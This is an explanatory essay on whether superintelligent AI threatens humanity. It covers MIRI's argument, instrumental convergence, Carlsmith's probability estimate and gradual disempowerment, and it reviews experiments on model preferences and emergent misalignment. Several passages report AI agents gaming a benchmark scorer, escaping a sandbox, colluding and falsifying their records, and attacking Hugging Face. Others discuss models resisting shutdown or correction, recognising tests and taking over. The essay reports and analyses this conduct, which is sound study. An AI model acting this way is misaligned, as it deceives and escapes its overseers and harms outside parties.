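A goal is open-ended if more resources would always help achieve it, as with making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom pointed out that even a machine with the goal of making exactly ten might keep checking forever that it had succeeded.

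The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, makes the case most forcefully. *The Problem* sets out MIRI's full argument, and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defend the same conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Someone could accept most steps of the argument and still be far less confident, because the conclusion depends on all of them.

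### What training leaves open

Programmers build a modern AI system as a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers until the network's outputs score well. They do not write the system's goals into it. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Geoffrey Hinton compared designing this procedure to designing the principle of evolution. People understand the procedure but not the complicated network it produces.

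Suppose a company trains an assistant on ratings from human judges. It might get an assistant that aims to help people, or one that aims for high ratings. The two behave alike as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones, so training on the ratings doesn't favour either. They start to behave differently once the assistant can write a wrong answer that the judges will prefer.

MIRI distinguishes two problems in aligning a superintelligence. The first, outer alignment, is choosing a target that wouldn't lead to disaster if the system pursued it. *Why ASI alignment is hard* gives the toy example of telling a superintelligence to end all human suffering, which it might do by killing everyone painlessly. The second, inner alignment, is getting the system to pursue the chosen target at all, and MIRI considers this the more basic difficulty. Its main evidence is an analogy with human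 evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want sweet and fatty food, which used to be a sign of good nutrition, and they kept the taste after inventing junk food. MIRI expects AI systems to pick up similar stand-ins for what their developers wanted, and to pursue them in unintended ways once they are clever enough to find new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the evolutionary analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, argues that their book offers an extended metaphor rather than a theory that data could refute. *The Problem* lays out its premises in order, but part of this criticism applies to it too. MIRI holds that a superintelligence with bad goals would behave well until it could seize power, so good behaviour in tests can hardly count against the theory. MIRI may be right about that, but its confidence then has to come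 from reasoning and analogy, which leave too much room for error to justify 90%.

Another argument for expecting the wrong goal relies on counting, as Fox's did. In the version that *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out, few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so people should expect a superintelligence to have an unsafe goal unless there is a special reason to think training favours safe ones. MIRI similarly compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose.

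*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. The paper points out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. For example, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label a hundred new handwritten digits, and only one is entirely correct. If counting were a good guide, a network that fitted its training examples would do no better than chance on new ones. In practice, networks trained to read digits label nearly all new ones correctly, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

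This is a good objection to the bare count, but it does not establish that training favours the goals developers want. Researchers had to work to get networks that handled new examples, and they succeeded partly because a misread digit is easy to notice and does no harm. A mistaken goal might be much harder to notice, and the ratings assistant would pass every test its judges knew how to set.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a goal in the sense the argument requires. It may have only a large collection of habits that suit the situations it was trained on, and not be trying to maximise anything. MIRI replies that the argument doesn't depend on inner desire. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but if an opponent blocks one plan it finds another, and it never plays less hard out of mercy. MIRI thinks any system that can finish a long and difficult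 project must persist in much the same way.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) took seriously the possibility that an AI could be a collection of habits. In an exchange with Soares, the philosopher Carlsmith gave the example of a squirrel, which hides nuts for the winter without doing everything else that would help it survive. Perhaps an AI could design extraordinary machines in a similarly mechanical way. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that this would be the best way known to save the world if it were feasible, but he did not expect it to be.

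MIRI is probably right that developers will build persistent AI systems, because customers will pay for systems that can work on their own for weeks. But a system can be persistent within a task without having an open-ended goal, just as a good builder works around obstacles to finishing a house but stops if the owner cancels the job.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous. Without special precautions, he said, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, since it can't win games while it is off, and would try to get more computers, since they would help it play better. He called such tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

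Bostrom generalised the point into what people now call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that calculates pi and one that protects coral reefs both need electricity.

Omohundro's argument does not assume that machines have an urge to dominate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected in 2019 that this urge evolved in social animals and that intelligence does not produce it, and Rafizadeh's essay made a similar point. They may well be right about the urge, but the argument concerns what helps a machine reach its goal. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's queen because the capture makes winning more likely. Likewise, if a robot's only goal is to bring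 coffee and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off first, disabling the switch makes it more likely to succeed.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the earlier arguments compelling but mostly philosophical, and offered mathematical models instead. A toy case illustrates one kind of proof in this field. An agent has ten possible futures. In one, somebody switches it off now, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal ranks the ten in random order, shutdown ranks first one time in ten, so nine goals in ten give the agent a reason to stay on. With a thousand futures, the figure is 999 in a thousand.

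Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this type and applies them to the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model and to a later one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The toy case has at least two gaps. It draws goals at random, an assumption Belrose and Pope rejected, and a preference for staying on falls well short of a reason to overthrow anyone. If the agent would lose more than it gained by resisting, it would let people switch it off.

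Developers might also train a system to accept shutdown and correction, which would be the explicit counteracting that Omohundro had in mind. MIRI worries that an AI could become powerful before its goal is right. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it will nearly always have reason to keep the goal it has, so it would then try to prevent the correction. If developers get it to welcome correction while it is still weak, that particular conflict need not arise, though they would have to know that they had succeeded.

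### Whether it would bargain, leave or find people useful

MIRI gives several reasons why an indifferent superintelligence would not leave people alone. People need air, water, sunlight and land, which a superintelligence could use for almost any goal, and as MIRI puts it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals, even if they couldn't fight it themselves. It might also kill them by accident. If it built factories at an exponential rate, their waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, by MIRI's estimate.

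An AI might prefer to make a deal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's “basic AI drives” and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI which is unsure of winning is less likely to succeed in a conflict and also less inclined to start one. To put numbers on this, suppose an AI values complete control at 1, a failed rebellion at 0 and the share people offer it at *s*. If its chance of winning is *p*, rebellion pays only when

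*p* > *s*

Suppose winning a conflict with humans is worth 1 to an AI and losing is worth 0. If the AI has an even chance of winning, it should accept an offer worth 0.6 to it. If it grows strong enough to have a 0.999 chance, it should accept only an offer worth nearly as much to it as winning. A small share of the world's resources might be worth that much to an AI with modest needs, but not to one that wants endless digits of pi. Bargaining therefore looks promising with early systems and much less so with a superintelligence that has open-ended goals.

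People might survive because they remained useful to a superintelligence. Economists since David Ricardo have known that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. MIRI answers that the stronger party will trade only while it gains more from trade than from force, and, like Fox, uses horses as an example. Even without force, Ricardo's principle does not guarantee people a living. A farmer may always have something to sell to a superintelligence, but if her field could power machines that do a thousand times her work, the rent on it will be more than she can earn.

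The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could exploit the whole solar system could leave people the entire planet and lose almost none of the available energy. If it cared about them even slightly, it probably would. An AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that much, and it would have to begin on Earth anyway, since its first power stations and factories would be here. The argument for extinction therefore depends heavily on whether the AI cares about people slightly or not at all. The argument for loss of control depends less on this, because an AI that cared slightly could keep people comfortable without letting them make any important decisions.

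### Whether it would win

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as normal people. Such a nation would do about 190 years of thinking in one week. MIRI compares a war against it to an eleventh-century army fighting a twenty-first-century one.

But thinking is only part of research. MIRI acknowledges that a car a hundred times as fast would not make grocery shopping a hundred times as fast, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. It expects a superintelligence to work around such delays as the designers of space probes do, with careful planning, simulations and very few physical tests, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could build and test much faster than large machines. Soares, who is more confident still, thinks a superintelligence would need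 little more than skill at designing proteins to build machines small enough to enter everyone's bloodstream and kill them at once.

Carlsmith was not convinced that such a victory would be easy. An AI seeking power would need computers, money and laboratories, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. It would also face human defenders with their own AI systems. He found the common comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but weak. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are cleverer, but chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled theirs. A single person without tools or education might do worse in the wild than a chimpanzee.

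Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the institutional side of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and regulators slow its use where mistakes are deadly. They argue that a system has only as much power as people give it, and that people will not give much to one that has failed at smaller jobs. A machine that followed instructions so literally that it would kill people would show this flaw long before anyone put it in charge of a steelworks.

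That filter should stop a clumsy AI, but it is less likely to stop one that knows when people are watching. MIRI compares testing such an AI to watching a politician play a board game to judge whether he will abuse power. The filter also depends on people continuing to withhold power, and Carlsmith expects competition to weaken their caution. If one bank lets an AI trade without supervision and makes more money, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor have better grounds for doubting a sudden conquest than for assuming that institutions will stay careful for decades.

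The faster AI improves, the less time people have to react. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and cites the board game Go, in which programs went from losing to every professional to beating the best within a year. Sceptics expect slower growth. In a 2010 article, the technologist Ramez Naam imagined a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a better chip but then has to wait for somebody to manufacture it. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that human power comes from a whole economy of people and tools that depend on one another, so no single part can easily get far ahead of the rest. If he is right, no single machine would suddenly be able to overpower humanity.

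Carlsmith accepts that growth may be gradual but denies that this removes the danger. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person rules the world. Similarly, many AI systems with bad goals could leave people powerless even if no one system dominated the others.

If AI became more capable gradually, people would get warnings. Weak systems that lied or tried to escape would alarm people, and societies have sometimes held back from a technology, as they did with human cloning. But Carlsmith thinks warnings may not be enough. Penalising an AI for lying might teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects. People may also fail to act on a warning. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but governments have not stopped climate change.

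In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that three years with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, since researchers could use that time to study the systems and get useful work from them. A defender of MIRI's position compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers can study it as a baby, but they won't find out whether they can control an adult until it is big enough to burn the city down. The commenter answered that most things that work in one setting also work in another, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. An AI that deliberately hid its aims until it was strong would be an exception. The commenter granted that this would be dangerous, but saw no reason why methods that prevented such deception in weaker systems should suddenly fail just when a takeover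 became possible. Theory alone can't settle whether those methods would keep working.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research and charities. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In symbols, the chance that all six hold is

P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × P(*A*₆ | *A*₁, …, *A*₅)

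The systems he had in mind outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
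| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision for either figure. Low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

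People who believe in convergence could dispute the last premise, because if superintelligent machines tend towards good values, a future they controlled might be a good one. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may even prove right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

Critics say that breaking an argument into many steps biases the answer downwards, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any statement a probability near 100%, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Somebody in a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage might put the chance of something worse well above 40%. Small errors also compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were ten percentage points too low, the correct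 result would be 12%. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody released a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith acknowledges all of this, and says that his product is strictly a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070.

Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak support for his estimate, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low. Hardly any of the gap comes from how soon they expect powerful AI, since Soares's figure for the first premise and Carlsmith's for the other two would give only 6%. They mainly disagree about whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and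 whether dangerous ones would go on to defeat humanity, and dividing the argument into different premises won't resolve that.

Carlsmith points out that using fewer premises also has a risk, because readers may not notice how many things have to go wrong. *The Problem* gives one figure for the whole chain, so readers can't see which step MIRI doubts most. Carlsmith's figures for each premise are more useful than his total, because a reader who thinks institutions would stop a rogue AI can lower the fifth figure and see how the total changes. In November 2025, about three and a half years after revising the estimate, Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

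### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future even if no machine rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, income will no longer go mainly to workers, and they will lose their main way of influencing what the economy produces.

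Each decision along the way may be sensible. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that lets an AI decide in seconds. Students see that machines will soon do translation, so fewer train as translators, which makes it harder to return to human translation. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to care what its citizens think, as does one that lives on oil revenue. Companies that profit from the change can spend money persuading voters and officials to allow more of it. By the time people object, they may lack both the skills to take over the work and the influence to insist on doing so.

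Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich by present standards, perhaps on a state income, while machines make nearly all the important decisions and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to people. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to people losing paid work and then being unable to meet basic needs. It classes the harm as unintentional and caused by many systems together. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent this harm, because the owners' own incentives drive the process.

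The argument is more convincing about why nobody would need to plan any of this than about why the loss must be permanent. Retired people do no paid work, yet they keep their savings and their votes, and politicians seek their support. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among people who still work, pay taxes and serve in the police and the army, and that a state that needed no such people would be something new. That is true, but a state could also write its citizens' claims into law while they still have the power to demand it.

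Such a process would also take years, and a lot could interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without a break while people lose their influence. AI companies need investors, electricity and political permission, and a society in which millions had lost their jobs might withdraw any of these. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out resistance, but they think countries and firms that held back would lose ground to those that did not. They know of no concrete plan that would plausibly stop the process.

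## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Existing AI systems provide at least a partial test of two of the disputed claims. According to the convergence thesis, values improve as systems become more capable. MIRI, by contrast, starts from the concern that developers cannot be sure what goals their training has produced. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which learn to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing and are then trained further as useful assistants. Companies also run these models as agents, which use a computer to carry out long tasks on their own.

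### Whether preferences become more coherent and more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have anything like values or merely repeat scattered opinions from their training text. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time and made each one choose the event it preferred. They also swapped the order, in case a model favoured whichever event came first.

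They then looked for a single ranking that would explain each model's choices. Every event *x* received an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some inconsistency, and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 50% if the two averages are equal and 84% if they differ by the amount in the denominator. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model behaves as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

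More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more consistent preferences. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The models' rankings also partly matched their free-form answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

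The rankings also became more similar as models became more capable, which is half of what the convergence thesis predicts. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happened because developers train their models on much the same text, in which case the models could also share that text's errors.

The other half of the thesis is that the shared values should be good, and the results on this were mixed. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, although a few capable ones were not. The more capable models were also less willing to have their preferences changed in future, as Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals would suggest. The experiment measured only hypothetical choices, and the paper does not claim that any model resisted retraining.

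The most notorious result concerned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. This finding is weaker than it looks. To calculate the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

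If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. *a* measures how strongly the number of people who live or die affects the model's choices. If that effect is weak, *a* is small, and even a faint preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. The models also had to choose one of two options and could not call them equally good. GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked directly. *Utility Engineering* treats the denial as a sign of hidden values, but the method may instead have magnified a weak association into something that looks like a policy.

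The preferences were also fairly easy to change. The team retrained a small model from Meta to match the choices of a citizens' assembly simulated with a language model and American census data. The Meta model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. Developers can therefore move a model's stated preferences towards a target they choose, which is somewhat encouraging. The result also suggests that the preferences come from training rather than from intelligence itself.

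### How narrow training changed broad conduct

Training sometimes changes a model much more than its developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. But when asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the retrained model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving people or gave dangerous advice. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples included a request for insecure code for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what they implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

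Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews their work and reports that the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A tiny addition to a model's parameters can be enough to cause it. The retrained models may still refuse plainly harmful requests, so they have not simply lost their safety training.

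The effect is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could partly predict how badly the retrained model would answer a question from the original model's internal activity as it processed that question, before any harmful training. They also varied the training schedule to try to get a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well with less general damage, but had little success.

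These experiments are evidence against a strong form of the convergence thesis. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand snippets of bad code is very unlikely to have erased what it had learned about right and wrong, but it changed how the model used that knowledge. This result fits well with Dung's distinction between knowing and caring.

The results partly support MIRI's first step and partly count against it. The researchers trained for one habit and got a whole set of others, which is what MIRI fears. But the habits were related. The models seem to have learned that various kinds of bad conduct belong together, and training for honesty in one kind of task might spread good conduct in the same way. Nobody would expect this pattern if they treated all possible goals as equally likely.

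### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can break into software through a known weakness. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

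OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack to impossible tasks, which existed because the benchmark's developers had not realised that some of the weaknesses could not be used to break in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

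Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required. But they wrote in their reasoning, which the investigators could read, that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They therefore began looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were after answers to the test. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how answers were obtained, so the answers the agents already had would have earned them a pass.

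The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents took part in experiments that might have ruined their own scores, because the results would help the rest. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined it anyway, while at least one called the plan malicious and refused.

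The incident resembles the earlier example of an assistant that learns to seek high ratings instead of helping. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at a task, but the agents pursued a passing score. Along the way, they acquired allies, information and means of concealment, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing suggests they acted out of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

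This behaviour differs from the takeover that MIRI describes in more than scale. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had removed some of the restraints it puts on its products. The goal that Wijk and colleagues describe was to pass an evaluation, which is far from permanent control of anything. Some agents also risked their own scores for the group, so they were not all simply maximising their own scores.

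The investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the agents often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the researchers valued at about $400,000.

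According to OpenAI, whose findings CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises, the behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, and the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier occasions on which models broke out of their test environments and OpenAI failed to act. This weakens the hope, which Carlsmith discussed, that gradual progress would give people warnings they could use. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

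Nobody has yet established why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI plans to tighten security around its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning more closely, and do more work on alignment in training and testing.

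### Better conduct in Anthropic's tests

The most favourable evidence about recent models comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products. Its main alignment test is an automated audit that puts Claude in thousands of simulated situations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this model, released in September, had the best results of any so far. It was reportedly much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. Outside organisations, including METR, tested the model before release, but the audit scores are Anthropic's own.

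Opus 5.5 is more capable than its predecessor, Opus 5, and behaved better in the audit. This doesn't show that greater capability caused the better behaviour, because Anthropic was working on both. In Anthropic's tests of earlier models, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8, and slightly worse than an older model, Mythos Preview. If greater capability reliably improved behaviour, Mythos 5 should have behaved better than Opus 4.8.

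A good overall score can also hide weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which sets out the model's safety tests, includes a test of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Of the models compared, it was the most willing to help with legitimate security work and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. A model can become better aligned with the people it serves, by respecting the limits they set, without becoming better aligned with the people it affects, because it may be no better at judging whether a user intends harm.

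The same September document rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 cited an earlier rating of "very low" for another model, Fable 5. The September rating is based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault running through all their behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably contain lesser faults. It also lists ways this argument could be wrong. For example, dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

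METR reviewed that part of the report, but this was not a full independent check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

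The rating has stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, a more powerful model that followed in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. The rating is an informed judgement about present models in present uses, and the risk from a superintelligence could still be much higher.

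### Using AI to repair known faults

Misbehaviour would be less worrying if developers could reliably correct it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could do some of this work. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in August 2026. They set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery, seeking power and cheating on a measured goal. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. To compare methods they used

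share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap in their work on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Closing 85% of the gap would mean, for example, raising a model's score from 0.40 to 0.91 on a test where 1 is perfect.

The top-scoring methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had not seen. The methods the team selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The comparison with people was less fair, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to suggest an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

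In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. This matters for the larger dispute because many researchers hope that each generation of AI will help align the next.

But the agents were working on known faults for which people had already built tests. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods. Most of these reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The team did not check whether the improvements would survive heavy training on other tasks, which is how developers make capable agents.

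*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why success of this kind might not carry over to harder problems. When people can't easily tell good research from bad, an AI that learns to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Its mistakes may not look like human ones, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement proves little. The results of Chen and colleagues make it more plausible that developers can fix a fault once they can measure it, but they don't contradict this argument, because the agents had test scores to correct them.

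### Why people draw opposite conclusions

People who fear superintelligence and people who don't can accept every finding above. An optimist notes that the faults were found, often had an understandable cause and responded to more training. A pessimist notes that the faults came as a surprise, that some arose in the most capable agents yet built, and that developers learned to fix the ones they could see. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust good conduct in tests.

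A test may give the same score to a system that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when people are watching. The second kind must be able to tell when it is being tested, and present models often can. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings also indicated that when it did something reckless for a user, it was aware that it was crossing a line.

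The Hugging Face agents thought somebody would check how they had reached their answers. This led them to work on hiding what they had done, instead of solving the tasks honestly or reporting that the tasks were impossible. Carlsmith feared this kind of outcome when he suggested that punishing lies might teach an AI to tell better ones.

Several Claude models made a different mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a model got into the systems of outside organisations during a security test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These incidents are weak evidence of bad goals, because the models had been misinformed.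 They do show that what a model does in a simulation can be unsafe outside one, and that a model may not realise when it is outside one.

Tests are still useful even if a model can recognise most of them. If a model with bad aims recognised 99% of test situations, it would still miss about ten in a thousand, and it might reveal its aims in any of those. A larger and more varied audit is therefore more likely to expose such a model, and Anthropic's good results are some evidence that its models don't have bad aims. They are weaker evidence if a model would act on such aims only when it had a real chance of escaping human control. Testers can describe such a chance but can't safely offer one, and a model capable of using a real chance might also be able to tell the difference.

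Examining a model's internals partly avoids this problem, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 show that researchers can already detect some things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. But the researchers were looking for something they could name, such as awareness of being tested. A goal that nobody had thought to look for would be much harder to recognise.

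## How a superintelligence could benefit humanity

If developers manage to build a superintelligence that pursues what people in general would want from it, the benefits could be great, because expert thinking is scarce. It takes about thirty years to raise and train a cancer biologist, and she can work on only a few problems at a time. A superintelligence could run as many copies of itself as the available computers could hold, so thinking of that quality would become plentiful. Research would then go faster and produce better medicines, cleaner energy and cheaper goods, and people would live longer and more comfortably. But the gains could shrink at every step, since an idea may take ten years of experiments to test, and some people may be unable to get the medicines that result.

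### A century of medicine in ten years

The most specific forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on a task for weeks without supervision and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is near the lower end of what Bostrom would call a superintelligence. Amodei expects such systems to help build smarter ones, but he thinks the extra intelligence would add less than people suppose, because other things would by then be limiting research.

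He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the five to ten years after the AI arrives as they would in 50 to 100 years without it. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. The human lifespan might double to 150 years.

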